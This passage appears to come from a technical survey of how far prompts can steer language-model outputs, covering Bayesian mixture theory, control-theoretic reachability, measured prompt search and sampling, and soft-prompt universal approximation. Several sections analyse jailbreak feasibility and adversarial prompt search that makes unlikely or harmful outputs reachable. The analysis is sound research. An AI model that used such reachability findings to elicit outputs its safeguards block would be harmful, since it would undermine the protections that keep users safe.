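Genewein and colleagues defend the Bayesian view as an ideal that models approach as they improve. A network trained to minimize its prediction error over many kinds of sequences comes to predict like a Bayesian mixture of them, if it is flexible enough and training fully succeeds. For such a predictor, a suitable prompt exists for any single task with positive weight in the training mixture. They note that a real model may fall short because of limited data, limited flexibility, imperfect optimization or unfamiliar inputs. Their argument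 also assumes that training minimizes prediction error. Preference training optimizes something else, so the argument supports the mixture assumption better for pretrained models than for chat models.

Some evidence counts against the idea that language models treat examples as independent draws from a hidden task. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert knowledge from language models, describes a finding that these models violate the martingale property. For data whose order doesn't matter, this property requires a Bayesian learner's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it would make after one more observation drawn from its own forecast. If a model gives heads a 70% chance, reading a flip that it generated itself should not change that figure on average. A violation doesn't rule out the split in Theorem 1, because the components of that split can depend on the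 order of the data in any way.

### How behavior changes with the number of examples

The mixture account predicts the shape of a curve that anyone can measure: the probability of a behavior after n examples of it. In the formula of Arora and colleagues, with two components and one update per example, this probability is

(ρa^(n+1) + (1 − ρ)b^(n+1)) / (ρaⁿ + (1 − ρ)bⁿ)

where ρ is the starting weight of the component that favors the behavior, and a and b are the probabilities that the two components give to each example. With ρ = 0.01, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the probability rises from 0.11 with no examples to 0.17, 0.46, 0.80 and 0.89 after one to four examples. It then levels off at 0.9, because the prompt can bring out the component but cannot make it more extreme than it is. For the model that ignores its prompt, the curve is flat.

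Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small models trained on artificial data. They fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points on a curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula extrapolated best, with an average error, relative to the size of the values, of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve. Its fitted starting weights were also roughly equal, which is correct because the training data drew equally on all five sources.

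For full-sized language models the formula has no such advantage, so a rising curve doesn't show that the model is a mixture. It does show that, for the behaviors tested, these models differ from the counterexample. Prompt length also has a practical limit. Many of the models deteriorated near the end of their context windows, so Arora and colleagues discarded the last 10% of each window.

Bigelow and colleagues found similar S-shaped curves in other models. Their formula predicted behavior at steering strengths left out of the fit, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The largest model needed only a few examples to take on a persona. The formula also worked, with a correlation of 0.96, on a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news.

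The formula includes a factor that makes later examples count for less, which limits what this work shows about the theorem. Bigelow and colleagues take this factor from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which compares small trained models with ideal Bayesian predictors. The factor is compatible with the relaxed form of the theorem, but it does not follow from the idea of a fixed mixture alone.

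The choice of behaviors is a bigger limitation. Bigelow and colleagues picked datasets on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. This was sensible for studying the whole curve, but it means their results cannot support a claim about "any behavior". A test of that claim would have to include behaviors that the model rarely shows and that examples might fail to strengthen.

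### An impossibility argument without a mixture of behaviors

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to", and let the attacker change only the query. They assume that preference training makes harmful responses to a harmful concept rare without eliminating them. They count a model as jailbroken, meaning that its safeguards have failed, if the total probability of harmful responses is at least some small threshold p.

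Each probability distribution over the responses is a point in a space, and the points above the threshold form a harmful zone. This zone is large because there are usually many more ways to write a harmful response than there are safe alternatives in a training set. The attacker can move the model's point by up to a distance ε. Unless training concentrates models in an extremely safe region, a model is likely to lie in the harmful zone already or within ε of it. This likelihood is over the models that training might have produced, so the theorem doesn't establish that any particular model is vulnerable.

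This argument requires no persistent component and no long prompt, but it doesn't support the popular summary either. Su and colleagues assume that changing the query can move the model toward the harmful zone. If a model ignores its prompt, ε is zero, and the theorem covers only the chance that the model is already in the harmful zone.

Their threshold is also much easier to meet than Theorem 1's. At p = 0.01, the model that writes insults 1% of the time counts as jailbroken under every prompt, though no prompt affects it. Someone who draws 100 sentences from it has a 63% chance of seeing at least one insult. A nonzero probability is enough in this sense, but the insult comes from repeated sampling rather than from the prompt. A behavior with a probability of one in a billion would take about a billion draws.

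## What does control theory prove about the outputs a prompt can reach?

The mixture results rest on hard-to-check assumptions about a model's distribution over whole texts. Researchers can instead start from a system's mechanism and use control theory to work out which outputs some input can produce from the system's current state. For prompts, this approach has so far led to a proof that short prompts cannot make a single attention layer produce certain outputs. It has also led to an argument that whole models are controllable, but the argument depends on an untested postulate.

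### A language model as a control system

Control theorists describe a system by its state, the inputs that someone can apply, a transition rule that gives the next state, and a readout that picks out the part of interest. Bhargava and colleagues describe a language model in these terms. The table compares the model with a car.

| Part | Car on a straight road | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | The text so far |
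| Input | Pressure on the pedals | A token that the user inserts, or nothing |
| Transition | The laws of motion | Append the user's token or, if there is none, a token the model generates |
| Readout | The speedometer | The last r tokens |

Bhargava and colleagues' definitions allow a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, with only the final tokens read as the output. But their results concern output that the model produces immediately.

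A language model's state changes one token at a time and gets longer with each token, whereas a car's state varies continuously and always consists of two numbers. Each new token also comes from either the user or the model, while the driver and the laws of motion act on the car at the same time.

These differences rule out some standard tools. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and input, and computing the rank of one matrix shows whether every state is reachable. Transformers have no comparable test. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) adapts tools like this rank test to Mamba, a language model that keeps its state in a vector of fixed size, and derives an approximate score for each token's influence.

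### The argument that well-trained models are controllable

A window of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, nearly all of them gibberish. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) therefore restricts the question to "meaningful" sentences, defined as those one could assemble from snippets of internet text. In its model, the state is the content of the context window, so old tokens drop out as new ones arrive.

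They make a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability. This adds little, since full support already guarantees as much. The strong claim is that the model is controllable, by which they mean that for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes that sentence nearly certain. (They first allow only a single starting token. That cannot be enough, because each token can make at most one sentence nearly certain, and there are far more sentences than tokens.)

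The definition of "well-trained" requires every sentence that the model generates with probability at least θ to be meaningful. Almost any model meets this requirement if θ is set above the probability of its most likely meaningless sentence. The definition also doesn't require the model to be able to reach any particular meaningful sentence.

Two theorems support the strong claim. Both are about a conversation in which the model and the user take turns writing one token each, and both treat the model's next token as a fixed function of the window.

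The first theorem gives a necessary condition. Suppose the target is the four tokens a, b, c, d, of which the model writes a and c. Just before the model writes c, the window ends in "a b", so only the tokens before that pair can vary. Some choice of those tokens must make the model write c next. Since the target could be any four tokens, the earlier text must be able to make the model write any token after any pair.

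The second theorem gives a much stronger condition, which is sufficient. For a four-token target, it requires that changing only the token before "a b" can produce every possible next token, each from exactly one choice of that token, whatever the rest of the window contains. An ordinary language model would fail this condition if two near-synonyms in that position led to the same next token.

Soatto and colleagues connect the theorems to real models by assuming that a well-trained model maps meanings one-to-one onto meanings, where a meaning is a set of equivalent sentences. They call this assumption the most fragile element of their analysis and say it cannot yet be tested. In their experiments, they instead test whether language models can judge which of two responses people prefer.

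Even if the postulate is true, it doesn't imply the sufficient condition, because a map can be one-to-one on whole windows without being one-to-one in each position. For example, a program that always repeats the oldest token in its window only rotates the window, so it never maps two different windows to the same one. But changing any token other than the oldest has no effect on its next output.

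A later paper, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), describes the result as a proof under strong assumptions and adds that the probabilities involved may be negligible in practice.

Bhargava and colleagues object to this restriction because an attacker can type gibberish, so they allow every string of tokens, both as a prompt and as an output. Soatto and colleagues concede that they cannot predict the reachable set for gibberish inputs with their analysis. This is a serious gap, because one of the standard algorithms for finding effective prompts starts with random tokens and swaps them one at a time, without requiring the result to be readable.

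Soatto and colleagues also point out that developers can use control theory to defend a model. A developer can add inputs, such as a reminder to be nice, chosen to maximize the number of turns an adversary needs to reach toxic output. They don't expect this optimization problem to be tractable for current models without further assumptions. They also argue that a model should see toxic text in training so that it can recognize what to avoid.

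### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

Bhargava and colleagues' own theorem is about self-attention, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. A self-attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute one token's output, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, divides each product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and takes the exponential. The output is the average of all the tokens' values, weighted by these exponentials.

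Now put a prompt of k tokens before a fixed text of m tokens, and look at the output for one token of the text. Let g be the total weight on the text and D the total weight on the prompt. If Y₀ is the output without any prompt and V is the weighted average of the prompt's values, the output with the prompt is

Y = [g/(g + D)] Y₀ + [D/(g + D)] V

The prompt affects the text's part of this sum only through D. It can shrink that part, but it cannot change its direction.

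Y₀ is the sum of a part along the target vector Y* and a part Y⊥ at right angles to it. An output equal to Y* has no part at right angles to Y*, so the prompt must cancel whatever remains of Y⊥. This is possible only if the length of Y⊥, written ‖Y⊥‖, is at most D/g times the length of V.

Both D and V have upper limits. Let Mᵤ be the greatest length that a prompt token's vector can have, and Mₓ the greatest length among the text's vectors. The largest singular value of a matrix, σ, is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. No value in the prompt can then be longer than σᵥMᵤ, where σᵥ belongs to the value matrix. With σ_q and σ_k for the query and key matrices, the exponent in a prompt token's weight is at most

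α = σ_q σ_k Mᵤ Mₓ / √d

so the k prompt tokens have a total weight of at most ke^α. It follows that no prompt of k tokens can produce the target if

‖Y⊥‖ > kγ, where γ = e^α σᵥ Mᵤ / g

The target specifies an output for every token of the text, and if the inequality holds for even one of them, the whole target is unreachable. A larger g lowers the threshold and so rules out more targets, because the text has a firmer hold on the output. (The paper's appendix suggests the opposite, that a larger g may make targets easier to reach.)

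### A small numerical case

For a text of 20 tokens, each with a weight of 1, g = 20. If α = 1 and no value vector in the text or the prompt is longer than 1, then γ is e/20, or about 0.136. If the output without a prompt is (0.3, 0.6) and the target is (0.5, 0), then ‖Y⊥‖ is 0.6.

With four prompt tokens the threshold is 0.54, and the theorem rules the target out. With five the threshold is 0.68, and the theorem no longer rules the target out, but five tokens are still too few. They can take at most 40% of the total weight, so they can contribute a vector of length at most 0.40. They would need a vector of length 0.48 to get from what remains of the text's part to the target. The table extends this check to longer prompts.

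| Prompt tokens | Threshold kγ | Does the theorem rule the target out? | Longest possible contribution | Contribution needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | Yes | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.68 | No | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.82 | No | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.95 | No | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The direct check also rules out prompts of five and six tokens. Even seven may not be enough, because each prompt token's key and value come from the same vector, and a vector that gets the most attention weight may not have the value needed to reach the target.

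The theorem's bound also doesn't depend on the length of the target vector. If the target were (5, 0), ‖Y⊥‖ would still be 0.6, and the theorem would again exclude only prompts of up to four tokens. But no prompt can reach this target, because an average of vectors no longer than 1 cannot have a length of 5.

### How much the theorem rules out

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a target to be unreachable, and it rules out fewer targets as the prompt grows, because the threshold is proportional to the prompt length k. If prompt vectors can have norms as large as those of text vectors, the theorem rules out no targets once the prompt has at least as many tokens as the text. This is because ‖Y⊥‖ is at most σᵥMₓ and g is at most me^α, so the inequality can hold only when k is less than m.

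At realistic sizes, the bound may exclude almost no outputs. Suppose vectors have 4,096 entries and a length of 64, keys have 128 entries, and the largest singular values are all 1. Then α is about 362, and e^α is about 10¹⁵⁷. The threshold is enormous unless the text's own weights are close to this maximum, which would require its queries and keys to line up almost perfectly. Bhargava and colleagues note that the bound is loose when a matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones.

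The assumption of bounded inputs is less of a problem because most current transformers rescale each vector before attention, which limits its length even with a soft prompt.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem rules out exact vectors, while a user cares about tokens. Many final vectors lead to the same most probable token, so ruling out a token means ruling out every vector that leads to it. The theorem also covers only one layer. From the second layer on, the vectors for the fixed text already contain information from the prompt, so Y₀ and g are no longer fixed. Bhargava and colleagues describe the analysis of several layers and the nonlinear steps between them as an open problem.

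### Work on whole networks

No published work seems to have extended the theorem to a whole transformer. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) still states it for a single self-attention layer.

The surjectivity result of Jiang and Haghtalab does cover whole networks, but it shows that outputs can be reached, and only with freely chosen input vectors. A typical transformer layer rescales its input vector x, applies some function f to the result, and adds x back. Because the rescaled vector has a limited length, the output of f can never be longer than some number M. To get a target y from the layer, one needs an x that satisfies

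x = y − f(rescaled x)

The right side is continuous in x and always lies within a distance M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required x. Applying the argument to each layer in turn proves the result for the whole stack.

Attention without the added x does not have this property for all typical weights, so the full layer may be able to reach a vector that attention alone cannot. Jiang and Haghtalab also tested the result on GPT-2 and found input vectors that make the last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 New York Times article, which could not have been in the model's training data.

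This doesn't settle Bhargava and colleagues' question, because fixing part of the text also fixes x for each of its tokens, and the fixed-point argument no longer applies. Each layer can then move the last token's vector by only a limited amount, however long the prompt is. So there are final vectors that no prompt can reach. We can infer little from this about which tokens are unreachable, since most designs rescale the final vector before choosing a token.

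*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that whole language models map different text prompts to different internal vectors. This doesn't make every vector reachable, since there are only countably many text prompts.

Other recent work applies control theory to transformers but defines the input differently. The overview *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) treats a network's layers as steps in time and its weights as the input, so that training becomes a control problem. *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (2026) represents the tokens in an idealized transformer as a bell-shaped distribution and studies how its mean and spread evolve. Neither paper determines what a typed prompt can make a trained model do.

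Cheng and colleagues treat the whole model as a black box, sample prompts and record the outputs. This gives statistical guarantees for any model, but only for the distribution of prompts the experimenter chose.

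## How large is the reachable set when it is measured?

Researchers can measure a reachable set without analyzing the network. One method is to pick an output and search for a prompt that produces it. Finding one proves that the output is reachable, but a search can miss prompts that exist, so this method gives only a lower bound on the size of the reachable set. The other method is to draw many prompts from a chosen collection and record the outputs. This estimates which outputs are common under those prompts, but it can easily miss an output that only a few unusual prompts would produce.

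The reachable set has looked much larger in searches than in sampled requests. Searches have reached most of the likely tokens that researchers looked for and nearly half of the tokens chosen at random, while sampled requests have often failed to cover even simple scales, such as the average word length in a sentence.

### Searching for single tokens

Bhargava and colleagues introduced a measure called k-ε controllability, which is defined on a collection of pairs, each with a starting text and a target output. A model is k-ε controllable on this collection if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of k tokens or fewer produces the target. If such prompts exist for 97 of every 100 pairs, the condition holds with ε = 0.03.

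They took starting texts from Wikipedia articles and looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a single target token the greedy output. The table shows how often they found one.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's own 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token chosen uniformly from the vocabulary | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

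The second row is based on only 25 starting texts for each of the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b, so the differences between models in that row mean little. The last row is based on 616 pairs.

Among the uniformly chosen tokens that the search reached, a token's rank before any prompt had almost no relation to the prompt length needed. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Starting probability also predicted prompt length poorly, except that tokens that were already quite probable never needed a long prompt. A very low probability therefore does not make an output unreachable, though the example of the model that ignores its prompt shows that a nonzero probability is not enough to make one reachable.

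Some of the 54% of uniformly chosen tokens that the search missed may be unreachable with ten-token prompts, and others may need only a better search. The search tried about 26,000 candidates at each of the longer prompt lengths, but Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens.

Longer prompts might also reach more targets. For the first two kinds of target, the logarithm of ε fell roughly linearly as k grew, so each extra token removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this pattern continues beyond ten tokens.

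These early results come from models released in 2023 and concern one token at a time. They do not show that a short prompt can determine a whole answer.

### Searching for whole strings

Longer outputs must be harder to reach, because under greedy decoding each prompt yields only one output, while the number of possible outputs grows by a factor of the vocabulary size with every added token.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, measured when it becomes difficult to make a model produce a chosen string. They used soft prompts of one to five vectors and models with 160 million to 3 billion parameters. For each combination of prompt length and string length, they picked 20 strings and tried to find soft prompts that would make the model produce them exactly. Some strings were passages from books; others were random sequences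 of tokens.

The success rate stayed high up to a certain string length and then dropped sharply. For a Qwen-2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the length at which the rate fell below 50% increased almost perfectly linearly with the number of vectors. Book passages remained reachable at greater lengths than random strings, probably because the model can predict much of an ordinary passage by itself, so the prompt has less to specify.

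A failed search is as ambiguous here as it is for single tokens, but Meyer and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the slope of that line from the finite precision of the model's numbers. For seven models, the limit was about 8 to 20 times the measured slope. Accounting for how unevenly the models use the space of possible vectors lowered this to about 5 to 11 times. The true slope therefore lies in a wide range between the measured slope and the theoretical limit.

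The range applies only to soft prompts. A vector can take many more values than a token, so five typed tokens can specify far fewer strings than five vectors.

### Estimating a reachable set from samples

In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published work that starts from a distribution of prompts instead of a target. For a given starting text, they draw m prompts, let the model respond and measure a property of each response, such as its formality. If the property is continuous, they divide its scale into N bins whose width depends on the margin of error they allow. The estimated reachable set contains every value within that margin of a measured value.

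To see how many samples this takes, suppose we want to catch every bin that a response lands in with probability at least p. One such bin escapes all m samples with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. Since there are at most N of these bins, the probability of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 1 keeps this below a chosen δ by requiring

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p))

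The maximum ensures that there are at least as many samples as bins, although the argument above works without it.

With 10 bins and δ = p = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.005)/log(0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. More bins add little to the cost: 100 bins need 149 samples. Rare outputs add far more. With 10 bins and p = 0.001, the number rises to 5,296. (For an example with eight bins and the same p and δ, the paper gives 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073.)

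The theorem holds for any model, so the number of samples it requires may be more than a particular model needs. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, using 10,000 responses as a stand-in for the true distribution. Over 200 repetitions, a sample size of 104 met the 95% guarantee, but about 40 samples would have been enough.

A controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every starting text, or in the relaxed version from at least a share 1 − α of them. To estimate it, Cheng and colleagues draw k starting texts, estimate the reachable set of each, and keep only the values that appear in all of them. A value that is reachable from less than a share 1 − α of starting texts should survive with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. Theorem 2 therefore requires

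k ≥ log(εδ′)/log(1 − α)

Here ε limits the error in the estimated set, and δ′ is the allowed probability of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ′ = 0.05, this gives 57 starting texts.

All k reachable sets also have to be right at once. If each had a 5% chance of missing something, the probability that the guarantee held for all 57 would be only about 5%, so each set needs more samples than it would alone. In the formality experiments below, Cheng and colleagues used 61 starting texts and 204 dialogues from each, or 12,444 dialogues in total.

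The estimate can wrongly exclude some values and wrongly include others. With α = 0.1, a value reachable from 95% of starting texts should count as controllable, but if it never appears from the other 5%, it has only a 4% chance of remaining after all 61 intersections. The paper's claim that the method has no false negatives holds only for values reachable from every starting text. The proof of Theorem 2 also treats each estimated reachable set as exact, but a value that appears in 4% of responses, below the threshold of p = 0.05, would almost certainly appear among 204 samples and count as reached.

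### How much of a scale do ordinary requests cover?

For the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models to write a story at a formality level drawn at random from 0 to 100%. Another model had written the starting texts, which were conversation openings. The first request stood alone in the 0-shot version and came with five short examples at different levels of formality in the 5-shot version. A separate network scored each response, and the model then received an automatic reply with the requested and measured levels and whether the text was too formal or too informal. Each dialogue lasted up to five turns, and a response counted as close enough if it scored within 10 percentage points of the requested level.

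None of the models covered the whole scale in the 0-shot version, and all of them leaned toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered all of it by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57%. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, a single turn with five examples gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples, but the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B.

A model can have full coverage without doing what the user asks, because full coverage requires only that each level of formality turn up after some request, even a request for a different level. Of the three models, Qwen3-4B followed requests most closely, with a median error of 9 percentage points in the 5-shot version. In one dialogue, it answered a request for 25.65% formality with a sentence that scored 12.27%, then reached 25.24% after one correction. In another, it answered a request for 96.31% with a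 string of near-identical sentences that all scored above 99.6%, despite repeated feedback that they were too formal.

A model's results on one task were a poor guide to its results on another. When asked to write a sentence with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B only 7%, even with five examples. Qwen3-4B often wrote stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. But it was the only one of the three to reach full coverage when asked for an even or an odd number.

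SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but did not count as controllable on that task. This can happen because the estimate excludes a value if there is even one starting text from which the value never appears.

Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality scale in the 0-shot version. Accuracy improved most among the smallest models and leveled off at around 4 billion parameters. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for outputs spread evenly at random. These results come from greedy decoding, but sampling produced the same broad patterns.

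Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends on the model, the task and the starting text. Because the figures show a trend with model size, they may not hold for today's leading models, which are much larger.

### Why search and sampling give such different pictures

Short prompts can reach many tokens, including some very unlikely ones. This finding is compatible with the finding that control is fragile, because the two concern different sets of prompts. Bhargava and colleagues searched among all strings of up to ten tokens, including gibberish. Cheng and colleagues varied only a number with two decimal places in their opening requests for formality, which allows at most about 10,000 different requests. With greedy decoding and automatic feedback, that number and the starting text determine the whole dialogue.

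Sampled prompts can miss values that other prompts would reach. Few of the sampled requests led Qwen3-4B to write sentences with very long words. But a user could presumably type such a sentence and ask the model to repeat it, which would add its average word length to the reachable set. The collection that Cheng and colleagues sampled from contained no such prompt. They also checked by hand that some input could produce formality levels near 0 and 100%, so a gap in the measured coverage near either end does not mean that no prompt would fill it.

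An output's absence from a sampled estimate shows only that it is rare under the chosen prompts. The paper limits its guarantees to the chosen distribution, but it goes too far when it describes a missing target as unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. An output that appears in 1% of responses has a 35% chance of never showing up in 104 samples. An output that needs one particular ten-token string in the prompt would almost certainly never appear, however many ordinary requests someone tried.

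The two papers also count success differently. Bhargava and colleagues average over pairs, so a few difficult starting texts barely lower their percentages, whereas a single difficult starting text can exclude a value from Cheng and colleagues' controllable set. The targets differ too, and making one token the most probable is a smaller task than giving a whole story a particular formality.

Which method is more useful depends on the question. A company that wants its product to write at a requested reading level needs to know what ordinary requests achieve. If the concern is an attacker who can try any text, the sampled estimate offers little reassurance, and even a failed search is reassuring only to the extent that the search was good.

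### Measuring how strongly or how often a behavior appears

Ordinary prompts seem more effective when the target is a feature to include than when it is a point on a scale. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets at three levels of detail, from broad to narrow, for example enthusiasm, a celebratory tone and a specific word such as "hooray". Another language model rated the responses from 0 to 4 on how well they expressed the target, how well they followed the user's instruction and how fluent they were.

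On Gemma-2-9B, a plain prompt raised the combined score from 0.81 to 3.10, and the score stayed around 3 from the broadest targets to the narrowest. Activation steering did much worse on narrow targets. One common method, which adds the average difference between two sets of internal vectors, scored 2.76 on the broadest targets but only 0.07 on the narrowest. The trends were similar on the other two models.

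These scores are averages over test questions, so a model can do well despite failing some of them. Xu and colleagues also did not search for the best prompt for each target, so their scores may understate what prompting can achieve.

Other researchers estimate how often a single specified behavior occurs, whereas Cheng and colleagues' method only determines which values appear. *Lumos* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which is to draw prompts independently from a chosen distribution, count the acceptable responses, and compute a confidence interval for the true rate.

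*BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a bad output for each prompt, so the only randomness left is in which prompts are sampled. It samples 300 prompts per task. Even if none of them were risky, a 95% confidence interval for the share of risky prompts would extend to about 1.2%. One test checked whether models output email addresses from the leaked Enron archive with a probability above 10%. The intervals for five models overlapped, so the test could not establish that any model leaked less than another.

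The probability of a rare output is hard to measure even for one fixed prompt. If 1,000 sampled responses include no harmful one, a 99% confidence interval for the probability of harm runs from zero to about 0.5%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that plain sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero for models trained to avoid harmful output. Its method guides token generation toward harmful outputs to get a tighter lower bound that is still rigorous. This bound can prove that the probability of a harmful output under that prompt is more than negligible, but it doesn't show how much a different prompt would raise that probability.

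## Can a soft prompt make a fixed transformer approximate any function?

Searches for reachable outputs usually allow a new prompt for each output, but approximating a function requires one prompt that works for all queries. Theorists have still proved that such soft prompts exist for very broad classes of functions. The first proofs used transformers built for the purpose, but a proof from August 2026 needs only a single attention layer with random weights.

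Universal approximation is the ability to come as close as desired to every function in a class. The classical theorems about neural networks allow different weights for each function, while the version for prompts keeps the weights fixed and changes only the soft prompt or prefix. Some of the results below need a larger network for each improvement in accuracy, so they don't strictly show that one fixed transformer can approximate every function in a class as closely as desired.

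### Networks that store every function

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) consider functions that turn one sequence of m vectors into another, where each vector has d entries between 0 and 1. The functions must be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant C times as much as the input. For any C and any error ε, Wang and colleagues build a single transformer that comes within ε of every such function, given a suitable soft prompt for each. The error is an average over inputs, so it can exceed ε for some of them.

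The proof rounds every entry to a multiple of some small step, which leaves a finite number of functions. Suppose d = 1, m = 2 and the step is 1/10. There are then 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so there are 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, functions. A prompt of 200 one-entry vectors, rounded in the same way, also has 10²⁰⁰ possible values, so each function can have its own prompt. The prompt's 200 digits are exactly enough to list a two-digit output for each of the 100 inputs.

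The transformer gives every combination of prompt and input a unique internal vector, and its later layers map each vector to the right output. The example has 10²⁰² combinations, and the construction needs on the order of that many layers. The network therefore stores the answer to every query for every function, and the prompt only selects which function to use.

Much smaller networks are enough if one can choose a prefix. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. For functions from sequences to sequences, the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length. However, the prefix can be very long. For inputs with p entries and an allowed error of ε, the number of vectors in the prefix is bounded by 1/ε raised to a power of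 order p². If that power were exactly p², halving the allowed error for inputs with four entries would multiply the bound by 65,536.

*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) returns to soft prompts and again gives each function its own. Its construction needs only one attention layer with one head, which the paper describes as the simplest possible transformer. But the feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately, is still enormous. It has either a very large number of layers with four neurons each or two very wide layers. In the example above, the two-layer version needs about 6 × 10²⁰⁴ neurons.

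With error measured by Euclidean distance, the prompt in this construction has m(2C√(dm)/ε)^(dm) vectors. In the example, with C = 1, this gives 200 vectors for an error of about 0.28. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) applied the result to vectors with 768 entries, the size used in the language model BERT-base. They calculated that storing two input-output pairs, each with sequences of two vectors, would require a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) vectors, even with an allowed error as large as 30.

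This figure appears to come from reading the formula as m raised to a power, while Hu and colleagues multiply by m in their derivation. Multiplying gives about 10⁶⁴¹ vectors, which is still far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. The task doesn't require a prompt of either length. The outputs have 1,536 entries between 0 and 1, so a network that outputs 0.5 for every entry is never off by more than 19.6. It would meet the allowed error of 30 without a prompt.

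Hu and colleagues prove only that the prompt length given by their formula is enough for their method, although they call it a lower bound. Other methods need far shorter prompts. Wang and Lin (2025) prove in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* that a transformer of constant size can memorize n input-output pairs with a prompt whose length grows roughly as the square root of n times the sequence length.

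### A prompt that describes a network

A prompt can also specify a function, so that the network doesn't have to store it. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, Nakada, Ji and colleagues built a seven-layer transformer that reads the weights of a second, "virtual" neural network from the prompt and runs that network on the query.

Each layer of the virtual network multiplies its input by a matrix W and then, except in the last layer, replaces negative numbers with zero. Any matrix can be written as a sum of terms vuᵀ, where u and v are vectors. The prompt lists these vectors and labels each with its layer. For an input z, the transformer computes the dot product u·z for each pair, multiplies v by it, and adds up the results to get Wz.

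For example, the prompt can use two pairs of vectors to describe a matrix that doubles a vector's first entry and triples its second. The first pair is u = (1, 0), v = (2, 0), and the second is u = (0, 1), v = (0, 3). If z is (0.5, 1), its dot products with the two u vectors are 0.5 and 1, and the sum is 0.5 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 3) = (1, 3). The transformer appends this result to its input as a new vector, which the next virtual layer takes as input. A virtual network with 100 layers takes 100 such steps.

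The same transformer runs every virtual network of a given width, so better accuracy requires a longer prompt but no new weights. For a function of four numbers with bounded first derivatives, halving the worst-case error takes about four times as many prompt vectors, apart from logarithmic factors. Each vector in this case has at least 22,044 entries, and the size of some entries grows exponentially with the number of virtual layers. If the vectors u and v can have lengths of up to 2, a virtual network with 100 layers needs entries above 10¹²⁰.

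A second version needs only a fixed number of prompt vectors, however much accuracy is required. It has eight layers, the first of which uses an unusual sawtooth-shaped function. For functions of four numbers, 31,104 vectors are enough. This works because a real number has infinitely many digits, so a fixed set of vectors can hold an unlimited amount of information. If the numbers had a limited number of digits, the same vectors could distinguish only finitely many functions.

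Unlike language models, these transformers have no softmax in their attention and append vectors of real numbers instead of tokens. Nakada and colleagues also tested whether longer prompts help real models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models, scored between 0.8 and 4.5 percentage points higher on three sets of math questions when the prompt contained long worked examples instead of short ones. This is weak support for the theory, because a long worked example also gives the model more reasoning to imitate.

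### A single attention layer with random weights

Hsu and Lai draw their network's weights from a normal distribution, instead of designing them for the task, and never train them. The network has a single softmax attention head and no feed-forward layers. The query is one vector x, and the output is one number.

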